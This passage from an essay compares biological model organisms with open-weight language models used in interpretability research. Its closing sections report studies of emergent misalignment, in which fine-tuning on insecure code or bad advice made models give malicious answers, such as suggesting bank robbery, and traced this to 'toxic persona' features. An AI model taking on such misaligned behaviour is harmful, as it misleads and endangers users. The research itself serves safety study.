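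Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reasoned that a predicted structure adds little for a protein whose structure is already known. They therefore compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that had none. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, using a database whose curators link each protein to important papers about it. They left out papers about the structures themselves to see whether other research had changed.

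Proteins with known structures already had at least nine times as many papers on average as those in the other group, so Hill and Stein compared percentage growth. For example, if one group went from 90 to 99 papers and the other from 10 to 11, both would have grown by 10 per cent, but comparing the raw gains would suggest that the smaller group had fallen behind by 8 papers.

Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and the increase was larger towards the end of the period. The new papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports a link between AlphaFold and the increase. Biologists studying zebrafish, for example, knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 gave them the structure of a little-known sperm protein, which suggested how it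 might work with two others, and they tested the idea experimentally. Ryan Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, that such a group would previously have had to "just wait and hope" for someone else's breakthrough.

Groups this different might have diverged for other reasons, so the result is less certain than one from closely matched proteins. Some of the "unsolved" proteins also had a close relative with a known structure, which would make the estimate too low.

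Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their drug data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep private, so they could have missed a modest rise. Biologists may also have to work out what a protein does before anyone tries to make a drug against it.

Experimenters often determine a protein's structure by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them, and working out the shape with the help of a similar known structure. After 2021 they could start from an AlphaFold prediction instead. By early 2024, among projects that used this method, reported their starting structure and had no similar experimental structure to work from, more than half started from a prediction. Surprisingly, the number of new experimental structures hardly changed, so heavy use of a tool is weak evidence that a field is producing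 more. Perhaps growing the crystals and collecting the data still took most of the time.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also treat the same release as a natural experiment. They argue that AI can redirect research, despite concerns that it confines scientists to established topics. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million publications, patents and other records. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of the methods and the report. The study measured associations, so it can't separate the effect of AlphaFold2 from existing differences between scientists who chose to use it and those who didn't.

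### New research, or research moved from elsewhere?

A researcher who starts using a newly available mouse usually sets other work aside. Murray and colleagues note that scientists deterred by DuPont's terms did other projects instead. Some of the follow-on research in all these studies may therefore have replaced research on other topics.

If the work moved from the comparison group, the estimate itself is also too high. In the earlier example, suppose both groups would have gone from 10 to 14 citations a year without better access. Better access then adds 2 new citations to the first group and moves 2 more to it from the second, so the first group reaches 18 and the second reaches only 12. The estimated effect is still 6, but only 2 of those citations are new to science.

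Furman and Stern tested whether biologists had merely switched to the ATCC cells from similar ones. If so, other papers by the same scientists on related materials should have lost citations, but they gained them. This makes switching between close substitutes unlikely, though the extra users could still have come from an unrelated subject.

In the mouse study, switching could hardly have distorted the estimate, because the comparison group was so large. Papers on the newly opened mice received roughly 1,700 citations a year in total, so a 30 per cent rise is about 500. The comparison papers received about 40,000. Even if all 500 had come from them, they would have lost just over 1 per cent, which is too little for anyone to have noticed.

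The objection is strongest for AlphaFold2, because the main result compares research on unsolved proteins with research on solved ones. Unsolved proteins can gain relative to solved ones partly because researchers leave the solved ones. Hill and Stein describe a shift in the direction of research, and they cite a 2026 study by Qian, who found that experimenters turned away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well.

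Effort that moves from one field to another is not necessarily wasted. Scientists with more tools to choose from may pick better questions, and a new field has to draw its first researchers from other work. The early fly and worm researchers had all worked on something else before. Displacement therefore weakens the claim that a tool increased science as a whole more than the claim that it helped one field grow.

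These studies are also limited as evidence about the growth of fields, because each one measures follow-on research per cell line, mouse or protein in a subject that already had laboratories, journals and money. A 30 per cent rise in citations to a mouse does not show whether each new project led to more than one further project, which a takeoff requires. The method also needs a count from before the change and a similar group that the change did not reach. A new field has no earlier count, and if everyone in it shares the tool, there is no comparison group. For example, no second group of worm researchers had all of Brenner's other advantages but not his strains.

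## Why did some organisms stall, and what did the successful ones displace?

Nobody can test how worm research would have developed without Brenner's strains, but biologists have tried to build fields around other species, and some of those fields never grew. Histories of the fly and the worm cover only successes, so these failures help correct a bias in the evidence. If a field stalled even though its species had free stocks and people willing to teach, then sharing is not enough to make a field take off.

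### A crustacean, a flatworm and a mould

*Gammarus chevreuxi*, a shrimp-like crustacean up to 14.5 millimetres long, was a possible British rival to the fly. E. W. Sexton, of the marine laboratory at Plymouth, began keeping it in 1912 to describe its life history, then turned to heredity when a pair from a nearby salt marsh had red-eyed grandchildren. The zoologist Julian Huxley joined the work, and he and Sexton described animals with abnormal sexual anatomy or behaviour in *Intersexes in Gammarus chevreuxi and Related Forms*. Red eyes followed Mendel's rules closely. Sexton and Clark report an experiment in *A Summary of the Work on the Amphipod Gammarus chevreuxi* in which 251 of 1,004 young had red eyes, the quarter that the theory predicts.

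The Plymouth laboratory sent colleges *Gammarus* that all descended from one brood of a single female. Sexton's 1928 paper, *On the Rearing and Breeding of Gammarus in Laboratory Conditions*, offered instructions to anyone who wanted to study heredity in the species.

The laboratory lacked mutants. For ten years, animals newly caught in the marsh produced no second mutation, although a few more appeared among descendants of the first red-eyed line. Morgan's group, by contrast, had studied more than a hundred inherited characters in flies within about six years. *Gammarus* also took 34 to 40 days to mature in summer and two to four months in winter, so a line went through fewer than ten generations a year, compared with more than thirty for flies.

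More mutants appeared from 1922 onwards, but many variations had no clear genetic explanation. Sexton and Clark often couldn't tell whether a gene or laboratory conditions had produced an odd eye. Morgan's group had overcome the same problem by standardising its flies and their conditions.

So *Gammarus* had generous owners and a manual, but few new results for a recipient to build on. The animal may not be the only reason. Flies also yielded little until Morgan bred them on a large scale, and a larger effort at Plymouth might have found more.

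Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece, stalled in a different way. Biologists used them widely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ankeny and Leonelli do not count them as model organisms because they lack some features that the most successful species share. According to *Encouraging Model Organism Research* (2014), a notice from NIGMS, the NIH institute that funds basic biology, Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado applied for his first NIH grant in 1997 with little preliminary data. The reviewers backed the proposal anyway, and planarians recovered to become a standard animal for studying regeneration. A tool from *C. elegans* research helped. In 1999 Sánchez Alvarado and Phillip Newmark showed that RNA interference, which other biologists had discovered in *C. elegans* a year earlier, also silences genes in planarians.

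An organism can also lose its lead. Beadle, the fly geneticist who turned to studying vitamins, did much of that work with the bread mould *Neurospora*. In *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,698 papers from the journal's first hundred years. They found that moulds and other microbes were prominent by the 1950s, but the share of papers mentioning *Neurospora* later fell substantially. Mentions of the fly held steady throughout the century.

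### Does official status make a field grow?

*Neurospora* later joined the NIH's list of model organisms. The label could have helped the listed species by attracting grants. In *Publication trends in model organism research* (2014), Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen looked for signs of this. They traced publications on the listed species over 40 years and separately examined which organisms appeared in the journal *GENETICS* from 1960 on.

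The list began with the mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, *Xenopus*, *C. elegans*, baker's yeast and *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba. The NIH later added the plant *Arabidopsis*, the chicken, *Neurospora*, the water flea *Daphnia* and fission yeast. Use of most of these species grew considerably after 1960. But publication rates stayed roughly constant for fission yeast, *Neurospora*, *Dictyostelium* and even baker's yeast, so being on the list did not guarantee growth. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the species whose publication counts rose tended to have standardised strains and well-organised communities that exchanged materials and news.

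Baker's yeast doesn't fit that suggestion well, because its researchers had a common strain, a summer course, a database and the deletion collection. A likely explanation is that yeast had already taken off. Telis and colleagues found that its share of papers in *GENETICS* grew substantially after 1986, then fell from 20 to 17 per cent in the most recent decade. A flat count can therefore occur in a large, mature field as well as in a small one that never took off.

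The effect of the label is hard to isolate, partly because sources disagree about when the NIH awarded it. Dietrich and colleagues give 1990, when a report on the Human Genome Project named five priority organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the official list to 2000. Whether a rise in the 1990s came before or after the designation therefore depends on which date is used. The NIH also chose species that were already popular, so even a rise that clearly followed the label might have happened without it.

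The curators of PomBase, the fission yeast database, objected to measuring success by counting papers. In *Model organism databases* (2016), Oliver, Lock and colleagues confirmed that fission yeast research produces a steady 500 or so papers a year. They then counted annotations, which are standardized entries linking a gene to something it does. A typical paper yielded five to ten annotations between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, more than 20 by 2005 and about 35 in the years before 2016. They left out experiments on very large sets of genes; including them would have made the rise steeper. At 35 annotations per paper, 500 papers would add 17,500 a year, up from about 4,000 in the earlier period.

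This is good evidence that fission yeast research did not stagnate, but weaker evidence that it succeeded relative to research on other species, because papers on flies and worms have presumably become richer too. Some of the extra information may also come from having more authors per paper. In *GENETICS*, the average number rose from one in the journal's first decade to just over four in its latest. The curators also had an interest in the result, since they were arguing against cuts to databases like their own. Finally, richer papers don't show that the number of researchers grew, as it must in a takeoff.

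### Repertoires

Ankeny and Leonelli explain more broadly why some organisms keep a research community and others don't. They use the word "repertoire" for the combination of materials, skills, customs, institutions and funding that turns a short project into a stable community able to train newcomers. Their list of components, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, has about thirty items. Some concern the organism, such as its size and the length of its life cycle. Others concern the people who study it, who need efficient stock centres, a commitment to free exchange and "charismatic leaders". The rest concern the wider world, such as whether governments believe that molecular research will improve medicine.

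Stock centres, funding and research results depend on one another. A stock centre needs a funder, funders want to see results, and laboratories get results sooner if they can order strains. Ankeny and Leonelli argue from the histories of *C. elegans* and *Arabidopsis* that stock centres and databases would have disappeared without skilful management and constant public relations. The fly centre at Umeå closed for lack of a reliable income, which supports their argument.

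The idea is hard to test as a prediction, though. Several items on the list, such as dependable funding and a busy stock centre, usually arrive after a field has grown, so successful organisms will score highest today whatever made them succeed. A list of thirty items also makes failure too easy to explain, because a stalled organism will always lack something on it. For example, *Gammarus* had free stocks and a manual but no newsletter, and nobody can say whether a newsletter would have helped.

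Two cases that the repertoire theory should explain easily fit it poorly. By Ankeny and Leonelli's own account, early efforts to build a repertoire around *Xenopus* faltered. Yet *The introduction of Xenopus laevis into developmental biology* (Gurdon and Hopwood, 2000) lists the frog among only half a dozen model organisms in that field. Fission yeast has a good database, to which more than 100 laboratories have contributed, but the number of papers on it is flat. Repertoires probably explain why a community lasts better than why it grows, and why it lasts is closer to what Ankeny and Leonelli set out to explain.

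A proper test would score many little-known species on the list now and check in twenty years which had flourished. A funder could run a better test by randomly choosing some promising species, paying for strains, gene-altering tools and a database for them, and comparing them with the rest.

### Did the winners take researchers from other species?

The earlier studies of mice and proteins did not show how much of the new research had merely moved from elsewhere. For organisms, the most detailed evidence on this comes from neuroscience. *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* (Farris, 2020) examined which species American researchers used in grants and papers on the brain and behaviour.

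Farris put the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and *C. elegans* in one group. Researchers could alter the genes of all four with standard tools. The second group contained every other species and purely computational work. For grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research, Farris identified the species from each project's summary or the researcher's publications. For NIH grants and most of the papers, the counts cover only seven species from the NIH's list. Farris also compared papers on the fly with those on all other insects, and papers on the zebrafish with those on all other fish, and checked these search results by hand.

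| American research on the brain and behaviour | 1997 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grants | 200 | 70 |
| Share of those grants for the four species | 17% | almost 28% |
| Papers on the fruit fly | 53 | 106 |
| Papers on all other insects | 28 | 16 |

The grant figures do not clearly show that the four species pushed the others out. At the NSF, their share of grants rose from 17 to 28 per cent, but the total fell from 200 to 70, so their own grants fell from 34 to about 20. The NSF was spending about the same amount on fewer, larger grants, and most of the grants lost were for research on other species. At the NIH the pattern looks more like displacement, since grants for the four species rose while those for the rat, the chicken and *Xenopus* fell after 2003.

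Other insects lost 12 papers a year while the fly gained 53. Even if every lost paper had become a fly paper, that would account for less than a quarter of the fly's growth. Most of the growth must have come from other sources, such as new researchers, bigger budgets or people who had worked on animals other than insects. Outside the United States, papers on the four species also increased, but papers on other fish and insects did not clearly decline. So research on a popular species can grow without displacing research on other species, and something particular to the United States may have hurt research on the others.

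Farris found that papers had begun to shift towards the four species before the NIH published its list, which Farris dates to 1999, and before its 2003 plan to favour research with medical uses. Farris concludes that researchers moved first, perhaps encouraged by journal editors and reviewers, and that funders then reinforced the shift. New methods from the 1980s and 1990s for changing chosen genes attracted researchers, as did the later discovery that humans share many of those genes.

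This makes it very unlikely that the list started the shift. The evidence about funders in general is weaker, because Farris's NIH counts begin only in 1995 and the breakdown of NSF grants by species begins only in 1997. NIH grants for the four species were already rising when the counts began. If grant reviewers had started to prefer flies and mice around 1990, these data would not show it.

### A few popular species and many rare ones

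Dietrich and colleagues' findings seem to contradict Farris. The share of papers on non-model organisms in *GENETICS* fell sharply; *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (Martín-Villuendas, 2026) summarises the fall as from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to a quarter from 1990 onwards. Yet the overall diversity of species was about the same in 2010 as in 1960, and the number of different species had risen.

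Both can be true because a count of species doesn't show how many papers each one gets. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, 50 on the fly and other popular species and 50 spread over 25 rare ones. Later it publishes 75 on the popular species and 25 on the same 25 rare ones. No species has vanished, but each rare species now gets one paper a year instead of two. This matters little to a reader interested in variety, but a researcher who wants to build on earlier results for a rare species has half as many to use.

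*The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017), by Erick Peirson and colleagues, covered 817,239 publications and found that the diversity of organisms has increased substantially since 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this diversity levelled off in the 1990s. Model organisms made up 26 to 28 per cent of the organisms used in the 1980s and 21 to 22 per cent in the 2010s. NIH-funded research may use a considerably less varied set of organisms than other research.

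Ankeny and Leonelli use publication data of this kind to argue against critics who say that model organisms are "swamping out" other biology. Their argument seems right for biology as a whole, but the critics mostly complain about particular fields. American neuroscience could have narrowed severely without this showing in an average over all of biomedicine.

### What a few species can hide

Biologists choose laboratory species that are small, quick to develop and easy to breed, and these traits can make them atypical. *Model Systems in Ecology, Evolution, and Behavior* (Duffy, García-Robledo and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning from the biologist Jessica Bolker that such species tend to be "peculiar with respect to their own taxa" (the groups they belong to) but rather like one another. If Bolker is right, finding the same process in the fly, the worm and the zebrafish is weaker evidence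 that animals in general share it than it appears, because the process might be common only to animals that develop quickly. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk if they rely on a few models built in much the same way.

Inbreeding and constant conditions add to the problem because they remove the variation found in wild animals and human patients. Farris points to hundreds of clinical trials in which Alzheimer's treatments failed after working in mice, though the trials could also have failed because the theory of the disease was wrong.

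A popular species can also narrow the questions people ask. Martín-Villuendas gives the example of epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on changes in how genes are used without any change in the DNA sequence. Researchers who study model organisms concentrate on changes that travel through eggs or sperm and persist for generations. They neglect influences that reach the offspring by other routes and may last only one generation, which are hard to notice in laboratories that hold the environment constant. This is one case, argued by a philosopher, but counting papers could not reveal this kind of neglect, because a count includes only the research that was published.

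Defenders of concentrating research on a few species reply that deep knowledge of one species produces tools for many. By 2016 more than 500 species of fungi had sequenced genomes, but most had no curators and few experiments. Oliver and colleagues explain that programs fill the gap by copying annotations from well-studied genes, usually in yeast, to genes in little-studied fungi that descend from the same ancestral gene. Researchers looking for drug targets in *Cryptococcus*, which causes dangerous human infections, can therefore start from experiments on baker's yeast and fission yeast. PomBase, the fission yeast database, had five times as many monthly visitors as there were fission yeast researchers.

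Copying annotations works best for the basic machinery that all these fungi share. It can't reveal what is special about a species, and it assumes that related genes still do the same job, although Farris notes that genes with very similar sequences sometimes have quite different functions. Only experiments on the second species can show when that has happened, so the value of the copied annotations depends on somebody continuing to study the less-studied organisms. Planarians are the best example of exchange between heavily studied and less-studied organisms. RNA interference came from a heavily studied worm and made it possible to study regeneration in planarians, which regrow far more than that worm can.

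### How an early lead can lock a field in

Few young scientists now risk working on a new organism, according to The Scientist's *Funding Deters Scientists from Developing New Models*. Those who say so include Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for studying memory in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Sceptical funders and the lack of earlier literature put young scientists off. A species with many users has a literature, strains and experienced reviewers, so each new user makes it more attractive to the next.

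The economist Brian Arthur modelled this kind of competition between technologies in 1989. His model can also describe two organisms, A and B. Researchers arrive one at a time and permanently choose one organism. Half of them have problems that suit A, so A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8. For the other half, the values are reversed. Each earlier user of an organism adds 0.5 to its value for everybody by providing strains and maps and answering questions.

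At first each researcher chooses the organism that suits them better, so the lead drifts at random. Suppose B gets five users ahead. Those five add 2.5 points to its value, which is more than the 2 points by which some researchers prefer A. Even those researchers now choose B, and so does everyone after them. If each new researcher is equally likely to prefer either organism, one will eventually get five users ahead, after 25 arrivals on average, but nobody can predict which.

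The winner may not be the better choice in the long run. Suppose that each user of B would have added 1 to its value rather than 0.5, because its results build on each other more easily. If A gets the first ten users by luck, every newcomer prefers A, because it is worth at least 13 to anyone, while B is worth at most 10. With a hundred users, A is worth at most 60, whereas B would have been worth at least 108 with as many users. But no researcher gains by being the first to switch.

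Arthur's result depends on the benefits continuing to grow as more people use an organism. If the hundredth user adds almost nothing, the leader's advantage stops growing and researchers with unusual problems go back to the organism that suits them. Lock-in should therefore be stronger with maps and combined datasets than with ready-made strains, because maps and datasets can keep gaining value as results accumulate.

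The simple version also assumes that nobody can improve the loser, which is the assumption that fits biology least well. A new technique can add more to a rival's value than the leader has gained from all its users. Maize accounted for almost every mention of plants in the first decade of *GENETICS*, but *Arabidopsis* accounts for nearly half in the most recent one. Neuroscience papers on rats fell as papers on mice rose, after geneticists had learned to alter chosen genes in mice. In both cases the older organism lost ground despite decades of accumulated results.

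These histories do not show that any field settled on a worse organism. The fly bred faster than *Gammarus* and gave far more mutants, so biologists would probably have preferred it even if the two had started out equal. To prove that a field had chosen the wrong species, biologists would have to develop the neglected one just as fully and compare the two, and few funders would pay for that.

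## Can open-weight models serve as model organisms?

Biologists work on a species for years before it becomes useful for research, whereas interpretability researchers can download a new subject in minutes. They mostly study language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

Researchers need the weights because their experiments change what happens inside the model. Suppose they want to know where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. Through a chat website, they can only ask which city the tower is in and read the answer, "Paris". With the weights, they can record the activations in one layer while the model answers the same question about the Colosseum. They can then ask about the Eiffel Tower again and replace that layer's activations with the recorded ones. If the answer changes to "Rome", the recorded activations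 carried the location. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how much such access helps. They had an AI agent try to identify the subject of 33 models' extra training, which was narrow and covered one subject per model. The agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models when it had results from the activations and five prompts, compared with 39 per cent when it had fifty prompts and no activations. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary models, because narrow training leaves unusually strong traces in the activations.

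### From GPT-2 small to Gemma and Qwen

GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, was an early favourite. It runs on a laptop, yet some of its behaviour is worth explaining. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), places this work among the studies that extended circuit research from image models to language models.

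OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2, so researchers could study its mechanisms but couldn't watch them form. They can do so with Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights and come with 144 checkpoints, copies saved at intermediate points in training. According to *Pythia* (2023), all the models were trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can identify the exact data used up to each checkpoint. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models to track how the ability to repeat earlier text develops. Like the worm's cell lineage, the checkpoints are a record of development that anyone can consult without repeating the work.

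Pythia models only continue a text, so researchers who study chat assistants need newer ones. In 2025 and 2026 many of them used Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, often in sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It has 671 billion weights, too many for most university laboratories to run, but DeepSeek also released much smaller versions. Researchers also use DeepSeek's models as research tools. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) used one to grade the answers of the models it studied.

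### What open weights leave out

An open-weight model may come without its training data or training code. Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family include both. Without the data, researchers can examine and modify a model but may not be able to trace its behavior to its training, much as a geneticist can dissect and breed a mutant fly of unknown ancestry without learning where the mutation came from.

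Open training data lets researchers look for the origin of a feature. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the likely sources of features that cause harmful answers. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If a company keeps its training data secret, such a match shows only where a feature could have come from, because outsiders can't check whether the model was trained on those stories.

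Secret training data also make ordinary tests less reliable, because a model may do well or badly on a test if it saw the questions during training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and could not rule this out for any of them.

### Compared with the fly

| | Fruit fly | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Nearly alike after long inbreeding | Identical files, almost free |
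| Upkeep | Fresh food every couple of weeks | Storage space |
| What researchers can record | A small part of what happens in the animal | Every activation, for any input |
| Time for one experiment | Weeks for each generation | Often minutes or hours |
| Working life | A century for some strains | Months before a newer version replaces a popular model |
| What it stands for | Other animals, which change slowly | Other AI models, which companies keep redesigning |

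Every download of Gemma is an exact copy, so researchers avoid the trouble that Morgan's group had with hidden genes. But identical copies can't show which of Gemma's traits arose by chance. To find out, researchers need several models that share a design and training data but start from different random weights, called seeds. Pythia has nine extra seeds for several of its sizes, but developers of most models release only one.

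Researchers can keep using an open-weight model for years. In October 2026 Haseeb and Tahir were still experimenting on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024. But researchers mainly want to understand current systems, which differ more from any fixed model each year. A fly strain from 1910, by contrast, is no worse a guide to animals today than it was then. The strongest models are also closed, so outsiders who study Gemma to learn about them can't check whether their findings carry over.

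Popular open-weight models already have much of what Ankeny and Leonelli require of a model organism, including a standard strain, shared resources and many users who study them for different purposes. Their scope, meaning how far findings from one model hold for others, is less certain.

### The universality hypothesis

A geneticist who finds a gene in worms has good reason to look for it in people, because the two species share an ancestor. That is why the worm's *ced-9* resembles the human gene BCL2. Language models from different companies generally have no common ancestor, so researchers rely instead on the universality hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this as the premise that similar networks form similar circuits if they learn from similar data. The closest biological parallel is convergent evolution, in which separate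 lineages evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of squid and vertebrates.

If the hypothesis is false, every new model has to be studied from scratch. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote that researchers would then have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

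Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge too. For example, two models would fit the weak form if both continued a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the next word. To fit the strong form, they would also have to represent the words in matching ways. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, and less support for the strong form.

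Trott tested a simple case in Pythia. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and some heads mostly attend to the word or word piece just before the current one. Trott tracked these heads through training in four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds per size. They emerged after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps in all four sizes. Their growth curves correlated at an average of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The heads' locations varied. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

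This was close to the easiest test, since the models were trained on the same data and had much the same design. Trott also measured only where the heads direct attention, not how the models use them. But the result suggests that a researcher who finds a mechanism in one model should expect to have to search for it again in the next, even if that model has it too.

Features may match in a similar way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small models trained from different random seeds, up to the 70-million-weight version of Pythia, and found that their features lined up only after a rotation. In the same way, two maps of a town can show the same streets with north at the top of one and east at the top of the other. The features would then be universal, but a researcher would have to work out the rotation before copying a feature's numbers from one model into another.

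Some apparent differences between models may come from the tools used to study them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model, Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Finding different features in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. This is less worrying in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information, and that many of the others are different ways of dividing up the same small set of patterns.

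A bolder claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that models represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable. Researchers test it by giving two models the same inputs and comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. In 2026 they disagreed about how to do this:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that wider and deeper models get inflated scores on common measures. After a correction, models still agreed on each input's nearest neighbours, such as a sentence about Paris lying close to one about Rome. Most of the evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement disappeared.
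- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement on the overall arrangement as well, if the measure compares relations between inputs and not exact distances. The stricter the measure, the weaker the agreement.
- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction itself may have removed the overall agreement, which leaves the question open.

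Even real agreement may not extend to the mechanisms that interpretability researchers care about most. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they converged on how they represent inputs but not on how they reason about them. Untrained models with random weights looked more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from their shared design. Findings about how one model represents inputs therefore seem more likely to hold in other models than findings about how it reasons.

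### Models with planted flaws

Safety researchers study misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend, such as deceiving them. Naturally misaligned models are hard to test tools on because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains, the truth about them is often unknown. Researchers instead train a model to have a known flaw and check whether a tool can find it. They call the altered model a "model organism of misalignment". It corresponds to a fly geneticist's mutant, and the original model to the standard strain.

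The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on examples of insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. One version trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

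To find the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, they named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer.

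Outsiders could not repeat this experiment on GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues ran a similar one on four open-weight models. They too found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and personas that ignore safety rules. By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. This is evidence that a finding from a closed model can carry over to open ones, although features with similar descriptions may still work differently in different models.

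The amount of misalignment varies greatly between models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tried to induce it in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed a significant effect, with about 18 per cent of its answers misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, without mixing in ordinary chat, and got rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for the same three subjects. The two studies used different questions and grading, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

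For a fairer comparison, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model behaves badly in 20 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent after, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Average score |
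|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect general damage, since it also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8's unusual design may have protected it, because the fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, a laboratory that studied only Qwen3.8 would probably have concluded that emergent misalignment doesn't exist, while one that studied only Ministral would have thought it severe.

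### How far the comparison with mutants goes

A planted flaw comes with a matching control, as a good mutant strain does. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the misalignment rather than fine-tuning itself.

However, researchers who train a flaw into a model choose the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. A yeast geneticist who deletes a gene knows exactly what has changed, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights. In this respect the altered models are more like Brenner's worms, which had visible defects from unknown mutations. Interpretability researchers have the advantage of being able to compare each activation before and after fine-tuning.

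Haseeb and Tahir did this with their three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. In each version they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. With random rankings, the chance of even one such head would have been about one in a thousand. When they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output, misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical version, from 51 to 13 in the financial one and from 42 to 11 in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

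The final test used only nine questions. A larger limitation is that all three versions came from one original model, so they share heads for the same reason that related animals share genes. The result supports comparisons within a family of models, but it provides little evidence about whether different families share heads.

Unnoticed conditions can also mislead researchers, much as the dampness of the bottle determined whether Morgan's flies showed abnormal abdomens. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then retrained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist a second round of bad training. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they used answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they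 could make the model misaligned again. The OpenAI team had reported that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, so that result needs the same check.

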